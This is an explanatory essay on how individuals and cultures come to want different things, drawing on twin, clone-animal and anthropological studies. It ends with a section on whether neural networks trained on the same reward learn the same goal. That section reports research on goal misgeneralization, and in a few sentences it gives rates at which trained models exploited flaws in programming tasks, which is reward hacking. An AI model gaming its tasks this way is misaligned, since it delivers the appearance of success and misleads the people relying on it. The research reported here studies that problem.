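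Shifts in public opinion are weaker evidence than they seem that individuals change their minds, because some of the change comes from young people replacing old ones. An adult who changes her mind when her friends do may be seeking approval, as she always has. She is still learning, but not necessarily getting closer to what suits her own genes.

Byrnes grants that some of what people learn does persist. Regional accents last a lifetime and childhood phobias can too, though probably for different reasons. A woman with a phobia of dogs crosses the road whenever she sees one, so she seldom finds out that most dogs are harmless. She could still learn this, and therapists often help people do so by having them face what they fear. But a man who moves from Glasgow to London hears a different accent every day and may still keep his own at sixty. He hears enough of the new accent to learn it, so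 his ability to learn accents may have declined, much as a chick stops imprinting after its first days.

Many people also never come across the thing that would have suited them, which Byrnes calls incomplete exploration in *Heritability*. Everybody gets to try being honest, vain or quarrelsome, and by adulthood they know how much they enjoy it. Far fewer people get to try needlework, or living in Churubusco, a small town in Indiana. The average American has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of living there, but someone who grew up there has a much better chance because she knows the town and people there.

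In a made-up example, people have a one in ten chance each year of seriously trying one activity and a one in 200 chance of seriously trying another. After 40 years, only about 1.5 percent (0.9⁴⁰) will not have tried the first, but about 82 percent will not have tried the second. Lasting differences in who does the first activity will mostly reflect what people like, while differences in who does the second will mostly reflect who happened to come across it. A parent or friend who introduces a child to the second activity therefore makes a large difference.

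Byrnes uses the same idea to explain why an online community he belongs to has so many firstborns. Among surveyed readers with exactly one sibling, 72 percent were the older one, although birth order has little or no effect on personality or intelligence. He suggests that a nerdy younger child copies the music and games of an older sibling, who is probably less nerdy, and so spends less time looking for something that suits her better. A firstborn has no older sibling to copy and keeps looking. Byrnes is a younger sibling and didn't find such a community until he was 24. This is a guess, but one could test it by checking whether people who are much younger than their older siblings are also rare in the community.

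So learning probably continues for most desires, but people can try only a tiny part of what is available. Another reader of Byrnes's essay remarked that you might in principle be able to reach any way of life from where you are and still need more than a lifetime to get there.

### Same genes, same tank

Nobody can control a child's surroundings, so human twins can't show how much people with the same genes and the same surroundings would differ. Biologists can come much closer to matching both in animals.

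In *Emergence of individuality in genetically identical mice* (2013), Freund and colleagues put 40 inbred mice in one large enclosure. According to National Geographic, the mice were all female and lived there for three months, on five levels with tubes and toys. Antennas tracked each mouse by a tag in its neck. Over time, the mice differed more and more in how widely they explored. Those that explored more widely also tended to grow more new neurons in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. *What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?* reports that differences in roaming explained 20 percent of the differences in new neurons.

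The researchers measured exploration by what they called roaming entropy. In its basic form this is

roaming entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share of its time that the mouse spends near a given antenna, and the sum runs over all the antennas. If there were only four, a mouse that divided its time equally between them would score log₂ 4, or 2, and one that never left a single antenna would score 0. But two mice that each stayed by one antenna would both score 0, even if one was always by the water and the other in a flowerpot. The measure shows how widely a mouse roams and nothing about what it is looking for.

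The mice also lived together, so one might have stayed in a corner because another chased it there. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017) tried to remove this influence in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*. They used Amazon mollies, an all-female species whose daughters are clones of their mothers. Some fish lived alone from the day they were born. Others spent their first 7 or 28 days in a group of four and then lived alone. When the fish were seven weeks old, the researchers put each of the 94 survivors in an open tank on four separate days and measured how far it swam in five minutes.

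Some fish consistently swam further than others. In the fish that had always lived alone, about 30 percent of the variation in distance came from lasting differences between individuals, and the rest from day-to-day changes within each fish. Early company made no detectable difference. In an *Author Correction* (2026), the researchers reported that they had matched the body sizes to the wrong fish. In the corrected analysis, smaller fish swam slightly more, but the main results held.

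The fish's surroundings weren't identical. Four fish shared each tank, separated by sponge walls through which they could smell one another, and one may have found more food than another on a given morning. Bierbach and colleagues suggest that such tiny differences might grow. A fish that swims a little more could find more food, and so learn to swim even more. Random events in brain development might also explain the differences between fish.

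Measurement error can't explain why the same fish swam further on four different days, so at least some of the "everything else" in studies of human twins is probably real. But swimming a long way is more like being energetic than like loving football, so it isn't a target.

A few experiments come closer to showing differences in what animals want. Torquet and colleagues (2018), in *Social interactions impact on the dopaminergic system and drive individuality*, found that genetically identical mice in another large enclosure came to differ in how much time they spent in particular compartments and alone. *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila* describes fruit flies that prefer different smells, often for much of their lives, despite having the same genes and similar rearing. These are differences in preference, though a fly's liking for a smell may not be learned.

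Genetically identical flies also differ in how they learn. In *Idiosyncratic learning performance in flies*, Smith, Honegger and colleagues (2022) taught them to associate a smell with an electric shock. Some learned much better than others, and these also tended to do well when the researchers used a bitter taste instead of a shock. So the same training can give genetically identical animals aversions of different strengths. In *Learning is a fundamental source of individuality*, Manna, Brea and colleagues (2026) compared thousands of flies from 90 genetic backgrounds in tasks that did or didn't require learning, and reached the conclusion stated in the title.

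None of these experiments shows two clones with the same upbringing learning to want different things, as one man wants to play football and another wants to fast. A researcher could test for this by giving each clone free access to several equally rewarding activities, such as a wheel, a maze and a digging box, and seeing whether the animals developed lasting favourites and whether those favourites differed.

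### Trains and dinosaurs

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about philosophy and AI safety, asked Byrnes why, if children want to be liked and admired, they don't all take up the same interests and admire one another all day. Trains and dinosaurs have no practical use for an eight-year-old, so the interest seems to be mostly social. Yet one child talks about trains and another about dinosaurs, and each is bored by the other.

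Byrnes answered with a story about two eight-year-olds. Last night Joey read a book about trains and Billy read one about dinosaurs. Trains and dinosaurs are both big, loud and a little scary, which children find exciting. At break, Joey wants to tell Billy an amazing fact about trains because he loves seeing Billy get excited. Billy wants to tell Joey one about dinosaurs for the same reason. They can't both talk at once, so each keeps changing the subject.

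Billy and Joey might have read different books because the library had one copy of each. Byrnes adds that if both had read the same book, neither could have surprised the other, and both would have lost the pleasure of showing off. The wish for admiration can therefore push two friends toward different subjects, but it doesn't determine which boy takes up trains and which takes up dinosaurs. An accident at the library can decide that, even though the boys share the same drive and the same playground.

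The story doesn't explain how a book that someone read last night becomes an interest that lasts for years. The rest of Byrnes's theory can explain part of this. Billy's excited face makes trains more attractive to Joey, so Joey borrows another train book, and by next week he knows more about trains than anyone else in the class. Alternatively, Joey may have loved loud machines since he was a baby, in which case the desire came before the audience. Twin studies suggest that genes often play some part in such tastes, but they can't show what happened in Joey's case.

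A harder problem is that admiration often pushes children toward the same interests. In a class where everyone collects football stickers, a boy who knows nothing about football gets less attention. Byrnes's account allows admiration to push children together or apart, but doesn't predict which effect will be stronger. Perhaps children share a topic and compete over the details, so that everyone likes dinosaurs but only one boy is the expert on the ones that swam. That would explain why crazes spread through schools while children in the same craze have their own specialities.

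Identical twins could help test this. They share genes, books and often friends, so their hobbies should be very similar, but each would also gain the most from knowing something the other doesn't. If Byrnes is right about the pull of novelty, twins who grow up together should divide a subject between them more often than twins who grow up apart do by chance. If they don't, the library's single copy may explain most of the difference.

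## What decides which targets a whole culture settles on?

An accident at the library may be enough to explain why Joey likes trains and Billy likes dinosaurs. But such accidents happen to people one at a time, so they should roughly cancel out across a large population. They can't explain why men all over Pohnpei competed over yams. For thousands of people to share a target, something must be influencing them in the same direction.

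Researchers have three main explanations. People may respond similarly to the same surroundings, they may copy those they admire, or some ideas may survive retelling better than others. All three could be true at once, but they imply different outcomes when a community's circumstances change.

### The same minds in different places

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides use "evoked culture" to mean similarities that arise because people with the same evolved minds live in the same conditions. They contrast it with transmitted culture, which people get from one another. If everyone were replaced by an identical jukebox that held thousands of songs and picked one according to the place and date, all the jukeboxes in Rio would play one song and all those in Beijing another. The two cities would seem to have different musical traditions, even though no song had passed from one jukebox to another.

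One of their examples is food sharing among the Ache. Even a skilled hunter often comes home with nothing, so families do better if whoever has meat shares it with the whole band. Gathering depends less on luck, and the Ache mostly keep gathered food within the family. Since the same people follow both rules, a generous culture can't explain the difference. Tooby and Cosmides think people everywhere are more willing to share what they get by luck. If so, peoples who hunt large animals should come to prize generosity with meat even if they have had no contact with each other.

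Disease may also evoke differences between cultures. In 1993 Steven Gangestad and David Buss compared 29 cultures and found that people cared more about a partner's looks where parasites were more common. They argued that looks are a sign of health, which matters more where many people are ill. But neighbouring countries share ancestors and religions as well as parasites, so the 29 cultures provide much less evidence than 29 independent cases would.

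Surroundings also can't evoke things that people have to be taught. In *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, Henrich (2023) describes 27 American explorers who set off across Panama in 1854, against the advice of the local Cuna people. They were experienced outdoorsmen, but they couldn't make proper spears or canoes and kept poisoning themselves with wild plants and animals. Six died before a British party rescued the rest with the help of Cuna guides. The Cuna had lived well in the same forest for centuries. The story is about skills rather than desires, but many targets depend on a skill, so people can't aspire to grow the biggest yam where no one has learned to grow yams.

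It can be hard to tell whether a community's surroundings evoked a change or its members learned it. Robin Hanson's *Dreamtime Social Games* suggests that what earns status shifts with conditions, with famine favouring hunters and war favouring warriors. People might be innately ready to admire fighters when enemies are near, or they might notice who is keeping them alive and tell their children.

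### Copying the people others admire

Joseph Henrich argues that people benefit from copying successful people, even without fully understanding what they do, because it's often hard to see why a practice works. For example, traditional cooks in the Americas added wood ash to maize. The ash releases niacin, a vitamin that prevents a serious disease called pellagra, but when researchers asked the cooks why they added it, they said it was just their custom. A cook who left out the ash because she saw no point in it would have harmed her family.

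Learners therefore need some way to choose whom to copy. According to Henrich, they look for signs of skill and success, and prefer people who resemble them in sex or ethnicity. They also watch whom everyone else is watching. This saves a newcomer from having to judge every hunter in the village, but it also means that a man may attract more learners mainly because he already has some.

Henrich accepts that even good rules for learning can spread harmful customs. If the best hunter also wears a charm, boys who want to hunt like him may copy the charm. The theory predicts that customs will spread from admired people to those who look up to them, but we can't use it to predict which customs will spread unless we know what the admired people happened to do.

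Learners have some protection against being fooled because they notice whether people act on what they say, especially when doing so requires a sacrifice. A man who recommends devotion may not believe in it, but he probably does if he also walks across hot coals for it. This might be one reason painful rites help a religion spread.

Cadenas thinks norms can spread without a special instinct for copying, because people learn easily from approval and disapproval. A scolding can teach a child not to eat a poisonous mushroom before the child tries it. A farmer whose crop fails can't tell whether to blame the seed, the weather or his technique, but a knowledgeable neighbour can show disapproval while he is still planting. This works only if the neighbour wants him to succeed, and Cadenas argues that people in early human groups shared enough interests for that. Byrnes likewise thinks people absorb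 culture because their innate drives make them want to.

### Ideas that survive retelling

The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts that copying explains as much as it seems to, because people seldom pass on an idea exactly. Someone who hears a story remembers parts of it and rebuilds the rest from what seems to make sense. The story can survive these changes because people with similar minds tend to make similar ones. Its versions cluster around certain forms, which Sperber calls attractors.

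Sperber explains why some forms attract by distinguishing a mental mechanism's proper domain, which is what it evolved to deal with, from its actual domain, which is whatever sets it off now. Humans presumably evolved to recognise other people's faces, but masks, portraits and cartoons set off the same recognition. Similarly, the laboratory monkeys learned to fear toy snakes. People can add things they make to the actual domain, and those that fit it best have an advantage.

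The philosopher Shaun Nichols tested a related idea with a sixteenth-century book of manners by Erasmus. He found that the book's rules against acts people find disgusting were more likely than its other rules to have survived into modern manners. It's only one book, and those rules may have lasted partly because they prevent disease. Still, the result suggests that an innate reaction can influence which rules a culture keeps, even if nobody is born knowing any of them.

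Suppose some fishing families, who admire good sailors most, move far inland and take up herding. Under evoked culture, children born inland should come to admire whatever herding requires, even if nobody sets an example. If people instead copy those they admire, the children should keep honouring sailors for as long as their grandparents do, and change when they find someone new to admire. Under Sperber's theory, the old stories should lose their details about tides and rigging, while a fight with a sea monster should survive and perhaps grow.

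### A village that could honour sport or piety

None of these explanations accounts for why a community might settle on one target when another would have worked just as well. A small model shows how this can happen.

Suppose the people in a village can seek admiration through sport or piety. Each brings a direct benefit, such as health or comfort, which is 0.2 for sport and 0.1 for piety. Each also brings admiration, which is worth *a* times the share of villagers who admire it. If *p* is the share who admire sport and everyone else admires piety, then

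payoff of sport = 0.2 + *ap*

payoff of piety = 0.1 + *a*(1 − *p*)

People gradually take up whichever pays better, and come to admire what they do.

When *a* = 1, sport gives a greater reward than piety if 0.2 + *p* is more than 1.1 − *p*, that is, if *p* is above 0.45. If 46 percent of the villagers admire sport, sport gives 0.66 and piety 0.64, so people drift towards sport until everyone plays. If 44 percent admire it, the two rewards are swapped and the whole village turns to piety. Both outcomes are stable. In a village where everyone admires piety, for example, a lone footballer gets 0.2 while his neighbours get 1.1.

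When *a* = 0.05, admiration is worth too little to hold the village at piety. Even if everyone admires piety, it pays only 0.15, which is less than the 0.2 that sport pays with no admirers at all. All-piety is stable only if piety pays better when nobody admires sport:

0.1 + *a* > 0.2, so *a* > 0.1

An all-sport culture is stable for any positive *a*, because sport then has both the greater direct benefit and all the admiration. So there are two stable outcomes whenever *a* is above 0.1, the difference between the two direct benefits, and the tipping point between them is ½ − 0.05/*a*.

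| Value of *a* | Share admiring sport at the tipping point | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | None | Sport only |
| 0.15 | 17% | Sport or piety |
| 0.2 | 25% | Sport or piety |
| 1 | 45% | Sport or piety |

The value of *a* depends partly on how strong the innate wish for esteem is. A stronger wish makes behaviour harder to predict here, because we need to know what the village admired to begin with as well as the benefits of the sport. The benefits alone are enough to predict sport only if people care little about admiration.

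The direct benefit still matters across many villages. Suppose the villages are isolated from one another, and the share of people who admire sport at the start is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. With *a* = 1, about 55 percent of the villages will end up with sport, and with *a* = 0.2, 75 percent will. Sport would then be more popular worldwide, even though early accidents decided the outcome in each village.

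Henrich's point about prestige makes those accidents more powerful. Imagine a village of 100 people where *a* = 1 and each of five elders' admiration counts as much as that of ten other people. The elders then account for 50 of the 145 units of admiration. If they all admire sport, they need only 16 of the other 95 villagers to tip the whole village. Those 21 people account for 66 of the 145 units, or about 45.5 percent, which is past the tipping point.

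An online experiment by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) was close to a comparison of many separate villages. About 14,000 people listened to songs by unknown bands and could download the ones they liked. Some chose without seeing what other people had chosen. The rest were split into eight groups and saw how often their own group had downloaded each song. The hits differed from group to group, which shows that similar people with the same options can settle on different favourites. The songs most popular with people who chose alone seldom did badly in the groups and the least popular seldom did well, but those in between could end up almost anywhere. Downloading a song is a much smaller commitment than devoting your life to prayer, though, and the listeners were probably looking for good music rather than admiration.

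In real villages, people don't all care about the same audience. A boy whose friends all play football can ignore the devout majority, so the two groups can live side by side. The model also assumes that an activity always becomes more rewarding as more people take it up. But while the best footballer in the village may get plenty of admiration, the fortieth best gets little and might do better to take up something else.

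### Could punishment hold any custom in place?

Disapproval makes it easier for a community to get stuck. Suppose people who admire piety also look down on sport, and people who admire sport look down on piety, as strongly as they admire their own choice. A lone footballer in the pious village then gets 0.2 − *a*, while his neighbours still get 0.1 + *a*. Piety is stable whenever *a* is above 0.05, half the previous threshold.

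Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson took this much further in their 1992 paper *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. People will keep a custom if the punishment for skipping it is worse than the burden of keeping it. But punishing others takes effort, so each person would rather leave it to someone else. Boyd and Richerson showed that this problem goes away if people also punish anyone who fails to punish. Everyone then has a reason both to keep the custom and to enforce it. The same reasoning applies to sharing meat, wearing a woollen suit in the tropics, and even customs that harm the whole group.

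Their result shows that a custom can survive once it is common, but not that every custom is equally likely to become common. Groups with ruinous customs may shrink, break up or start copying more successful neighbours. Boyd, Richerson and Joseph Soltis later used records of warfare in New Guinea to estimate how quickly a helpful custom could spread as some groups replaced others. They concluded that a single custom would need at least 500 to 1,000 years. If that is about right, a culture could keep a harmful custom for a very long time.

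Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for roughly a thousand years. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in 1996 that many of these families were trapped in much the same way as the pious village. The practice began among the elite, where bound feet became a sign that a girl was chaste and fit to marry. Lower-status families copied it so their daughters could marry well. Once nearly all families did it, a mother who hated it would still bind her daughter's feet, because otherwise the girl might never find a husband. Manchu emperors tried to ban the practice in the seventeenth century and failed.

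Footbinding then ended within about a generation. In Tinghsien, a rural district south of Beijing, about 99 percent of the women born before 1890 had bound feet, but none of the girls born after 1919 did. Mackie gives much of the credit to reform societies, whose members publicly promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. A family that stopped alone would ruin its daughter's marriage prospects, so the promises let families stop together and marry their children to one another.

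The model helps explain how a custom could be so durable and then collapse so fast. Suppose the custom is painful, so that its direct benefit is −0.5, and the alternative is still worth 0.2. With *a* = 1, the custom is stable if everyone else keeps it, since −0.5 + 1 is more than 0.2. But the tipping point is now ½ − 0.35, or 15 percent, so the custom could last for centuries if nobody dares to go first, yet collapse soon after one family in six agrees to drop it.

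Daniel Kelly's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* distinguishes incentivised norms from internalised ones, which is much like distinguishing a means from a target. People follow an incentivised norm only for its consequences, like a driver who speeds once she knows there are no police around. Changing the consequences has less effect on an internalised norm. If mothers had internalised footbinding, a new supply of willing husbands shouldn't have changed their minds so quickly. So for many parents, bound feet were probably a means to a good marriage and not a target.

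Other explanations fit the end of footbinding too. Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates interviewed more than 1,800 elderly women in rural China and concluded that binding kept young girls sitting at useful handwork, such as spinning. When factories began to make cheap thread and cloth, that work lost its value. In the model, that loss lowers the custom's direct benefit, while the reformers' promises change whose admiration counts, and both could have happened at once.

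Mackie expected female genital cutting to work like footbinding, and campaigners have used public promises against it as well. If families mainly wanted to do what their neighbours did, nearly every family in a community should cut their daughters, or almost none should. But when Charles Efferson and colleagues (2015) studied 45 communities in Sudan, they found that rates varied smoothly from one community to the next, and many communities had plenty of families who cut their daughters and plenty who didn't. Families may have had strong reasons of their own, or may have cared about different people's opinions. So a custom can depend on marriage and reputation without having a single tipping point for the whole village.

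Kelly also asks where the motive to follow an internalised norm comes from. It might come from emotions such as anger and disgust, or from a tendency to imitate. But Kelly doesn't rule out that people have a basic motive to follow whatever rules they have absorbed. That drive would be even more open-ended than the wish for esteem, because people could come to value following a rule whether or not anyone admired them for it.

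### Does morality follow the status contest?

In *Morality is Scary* (2021), Wei Dai argued that most people take part in a contest for status, and that their morality follows whatever the contest rewards instead of coming from careful reflection. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai similarly describes the vast majority of people as "playing status games with other focal points" instead of trying to reason about what is right.

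*Metaethics and Metaphilosophy as AI Alignment's Central Philosophical Problems*, also by Dai, describes how such a contest can get out of control. Some value becomes the focus, often by historical accident, and people compete to show more of it than their neighbours. They eventually reach extremes that would once have seemed absurd but now feel like moral progress. Dai's example is filial piety in China, where respect for one's parents escalated until people held up as a model someone who cut off a piece of their own flesh to make medicinal broth for a sick parent.

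This goes beyond the village model, which covers only what people admire, not how far they take it. Once every son is respectful, a son who wants to stand out has to do more. Chinese governments honoured some people who went as far as cutting their flesh for their parents, but at other times they refused to, partly because they thought the practice was dangerous.

One vivid example can't show that most people's morality works this way. The theory also has trouble explaining people who stand by a principle when everyone they know will scorn them for it. Byrnes explains them through pride, which can depend on an imagined judge. Such pride is still a wish for approval in some sense, but a local contest for status doesn't control it. Dai also mentions China's move from Confucius to Engels, but a revolutionary government with an army was behind that change, so much of it may have been obedience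 rather than people swapping one moral system for another as the contest changed.

Byrnes agrees with Dai that human nature alone may not determine where a culture's values end up. But he also thinks every movement draws on something people find innately moving, such as compassion, spite, curiosity or a sense of justice.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* contains an imaginary argument between an optimist and a pessimist about where human culture is heading. The optimist describes culture as "more of a random walk", with no preferred direction, because nobody is in charge of it and people mostly follow local incentives. The pessimist suspects that in the long run people will drift towards whatever sets off their innate rewards most easily. If so, a culture's distant future might be easier to predict than its next hundred years. In Sperber's terms, things that merely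 trigger a drive would slowly crowd out the things it evolved for.

### What sixty societies call good

If contests for status could make any value the focus, we might expect some societies to despise courage or praise people who betray their families. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, looked for such differences. They started from the theory that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation, and used game theory to list seven kinds of behaviour that people should approve of everywhere:

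- helping relatives
- helping one's group
- returning favours
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed goods fairly
- respecting what others already possess.

When two people want the same thing, both do better if they can avoid a fight. Deference and respect for possession each offer a way to decide beforehand who gets it, so they are forms of cooperation even though they may look more like conflict.

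The researchers searched anthropologists' writing on 60 societies for descriptions of these behaviours, and recorded whether people there considered them good or bad. Quartz's *The seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity* reports that there were more than 600 written sources. Of the 962 moral judgments the researchers found, 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk, another island group in Micronesia, where people could admire a man for stealing openly because it showed he wasn't afraid of anyone. Most of the seven behaviours appeared in most of the societies, about equally often in every region of the world.

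Curry told Quartz that everyone everywhere shares a common moral code, but *Is it good to cooperate?* more cautiously calls the seven behaviours plausible candidates for universal moral rules. The cautious wording is better, because the method made some agreement likely. The researchers searched for seven things, so they couldn't discover how much of each society's morality was about something else, such as purity. Words like "brave" also imply approval. An anthropologist who thinks a society admires a man for charging at the enemy will probably call him brave, but may call him reckless if people there think him a fool. A coder looking for bravery could then miss the charge.

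Anthropologists also didn't set out to answer Curry's question. A book about a society may not mention returning favours because its author was more interested in other things, which makes the seven rules look less widespread than they are. On the other hand, a single passage can be enough to count a rule as present, even if it records only one person's opinion.

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the work to 256 societies, using software to count words connected with each of the seven behaviours. They again found most of the behaviours in most societies, with small differences between regions. The software avoids some of the judgment calls human coders have to make. But word counts show what a text is about better than they show whether people approve of it, since "he was no coward" and "he was a coward" both mention cowardice. The method also relies on the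 same kind of writing by outside observers, so it can't correct for what they chose to leave out.

Older research offers some independent support. Curry and colleagues cite a study of attitudes to crime in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia, which found broad agreement about which acts to tolerate and how severely to punish the others. They also cite a study by Marc Ross, who rated loyalty to the local community as moderate or higher in 77 of 83 societies (93 percent), but loyalty to the wider society that high in only 60 of 84 (71 percent). So people nearly everywhere may value loyalty, but they differ about how far it extends.

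The recurring rules count against the idea that cultures choose their values at random, but they don't show which of the three explanations is right. People everywhere have relatives, rivals and possessions, so the same conditions could evoke the same rules. Groups that honoured cowardice could have lost out to their neighbours. And a story about a brave daughter may be easier to remember than one about a careful daughter.

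The seven rules also often conflict, so each culture has to settle which takes priority. If a man's brother steals from a neighbour, he can help his family by hiding him or help the village by turning him in. Two societies could approve of both kinds of loyalty and still teach their children opposite answers. Which rule takes priority could depend on the sort of contest Dai describes. Filial piety is a form of helping relatives, a value found almost everywhere, but the people who cut their own flesh for a sick parent took it to an extreme that few other societies have reached.

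## Do artificial networks trained on the same reward learn the same target?

Artificial neural networks are programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of their internal connections, called weights. Programmers can train many copies of a network on exactly the same reward, change one other thing, and see whether the copies end up pursuing the same target. Nobody can do this with people, because it would mean raising the same child a hundred times to see how often he takes up football.

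Programmers can change the random seed, a number that determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples, both of which are usually random. Runs that differ only in their seed have the same reward and learning rule and draw on the same kind of examples, so any difference between them is due to chance. Programmers can also keep the reward and change the examples, much as one might move a child to another village.

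Two older experiments give very different impressions of how much luck matters. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On familiar kinds of sentences, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. But on new cases, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", scores ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent.

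In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game that rewarded them for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers later put it elsewhere, the agents generally ran past it to the end. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent still acts skilfully in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. Agents trained with different random seeds behaved the same way, but putting the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere.

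The two results probably differ because of how easy the rival solutions were to learn. For CoinRun agents, going right seems to have been much easier to learn than recognising a coin, so every seed led to the same mistake. For BERT, several rules seem to have been about equally easy to learn from the examples, so which one each copy learned depended on chance. The desire for esteem looks more like the BERT case, since no known bias leads people to seek esteem through football rather than prayer.

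### Red or green?

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a simple case in which chance determines which target an agent learns. They trained 100 agents, each with a different random seed, to reach a yellow line in a small maze. They then measured each agent's preference by putting a green line and a yellow gem in the maze and recording which one it reached first. Many agents went to the line first, and others to the gem.

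The researchers think the agents differed in which colour of light they detected, rather than in whether they sought lines or yellow things. A screen makes yellow by mixing red and green light, so an agent could find the yellow line by detecting either. Agents relying on red would go for the yellow gem, because a green line contains no red, and agents relying on green would go for the line. To check this, the researchers trained another 100 agents on a plain black background and offered them a red line and a green one. Many had no strong preference, and the rest split roughly evenly.

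The children in the earlier example faced a similar problem with sport and piety, but they had different histories of approval. The maze agents all got the same reward for the same line, which was always both red and green, so the reward didn't favour either colour. The seed determined both an agent's starting weights and the mazes it trained in, so we can't tell whether the weights or the experience led it to favour one colour.

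Some outcomes were very rare. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. If one agent in 512 turns out like this, a researcher who trained only 100 would have about an 18 percent chance (1 − (511/512)¹⁰⁰) of seeing one.

The order of training matters as well. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve learned to seek one object each, such as a red cross, and the other 96 learned to seek one object and then a second. The researchers tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes it had never seen. By giving each object a single score, they could predict about 90 percent of the time which of two objects an agent would reach more often.

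What an agent had learned to seek in the first stage still affected its choices after the second. When the two objects shared a feature, as a red cross and a red ring do, the agent's preference for the shared feature grew, and its preference for the new feature grew much less than it otherwise would have. Kamin found a very similar effect, called blocking, in animals. Swapping the two stages could change the final preferences considerably, but a simple model, partly inspired by Rescorla's work on animals, still predicted them well from an agent's training history. Brown and Young varied the objects and their order but not the random seed, so their results don't show how much chance would also affect the preferences.

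The two sets of maze experiments gave different results on which features matter most. Brown and Young's agents generalised more by shape than by colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, it chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed one possible reason. Shrinking the images for the agent made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth. The apparent built-in preference for colour may therefore come partly from how the programmers drew the objects.

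### Same scores, different insides

Language models usually learn in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Programmers then fine-tune it with a smaller set of examples or with rewards.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied 50 pretraining runs of small language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. Models of the same size got similar marks on multiple-choice tests, except for two unusual runs at the largest size. But their individual answers agreed only moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two models could get the same mark by being right about different questions.

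Such hidden differences can matter a great deal later. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small networks on facts about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Only the seed differed, and the networks' final errors were within 5 percent of one another. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each network to work out angles between lines joining cities. Each fine-tuning example used cities that were either all in the Americas or all outside them. On new examples that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 percent, and only 15 of the 278 networks reached 30 percent.

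Changing the fine-tuning seed made much less difference, except in borderline networks. Yang and Park also recombined the starting weights and orders of examples from ten networks. Neither a successful network's starting weights nor its order of examples reliably did well when paired with another network's, so its success depended on the combination.

The networks differed in how they represented the map. When Yang and Park trained two poor networks to copy the internal representations of a good one, the poor networks' accuracy rose to 28 and 27 percent. Copying the good network's outputs didn't help. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), 20 pairs of networks had different early training, then the same later training. Most pairs came to behave alike but remained different internally, even after 50,000 further updates. Similarly, two siblings who sit in the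 same pew every week may have differences that show only after they leave home.

These experiments mostly concern skills rather than targets, but luck also affects what a model learns from a reward. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares a reward for accuracy with a reward for faithful reasoning, using three random seeds for each, and measures how much the model's behaviour depends on its reasoning. The accuracy runs scored 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, and the faithfulness runs scored 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063. The faithfulness runs averaged higher, at about 0.08 compared with 0.03, but someone who had trained only the third run of each would have concluded that the accuracy reward worked better. Three runs of each are too few to tell how much the choice of reward matters.

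### Same reward, different starting models

The result also depends on what a model has already learned before the rewards begin. In many training methods, the rewards come from a reward model, a network that learns from human judgments to score answers. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. When scoring one-word answers to the question "What is the greatest thing ever?", a reward model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and one built on Llama to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same human preferences.

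The pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama already ranked words about relationships and words about individual achievement differently before anyone trained reward models from them. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on identical data. With about 77,000 comparisons between answers, the gap between Gemma and Llama narrowed at first but stopped closing about a third of the way through training. With 100,000 or more, it became small, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons.

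Training that directly rewards bad behaviour can also affect models differently. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers trained the character of two versions of a model, one using assigned rules and the other using rules grounded in values. They then rewarded both for exploiting flaws in programming tasks. On one benchmark, the first version then exploited such flaws 52 percent of the time and the second 13 percent. But on another test, when the training also included ordinary chat, both did so 37 percent of the time. *Countdown-Code* (2026) similarly reports that, after identical training, one model exploited flaws in 38 percent of cases and another in 17 percent.

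In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether pretraining or fine-tuning has more influence on a model's biases. They fine-tuned two pretrained models on each of two datasets, using three random seeds per combination, and measured 32 biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data, and the fine-tuning seed made only a small difference. However, the two pretrained models differed in design, pretraining text and random starting weights, so any of these could have caused the difference in their biases.

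### How much comes from the data?

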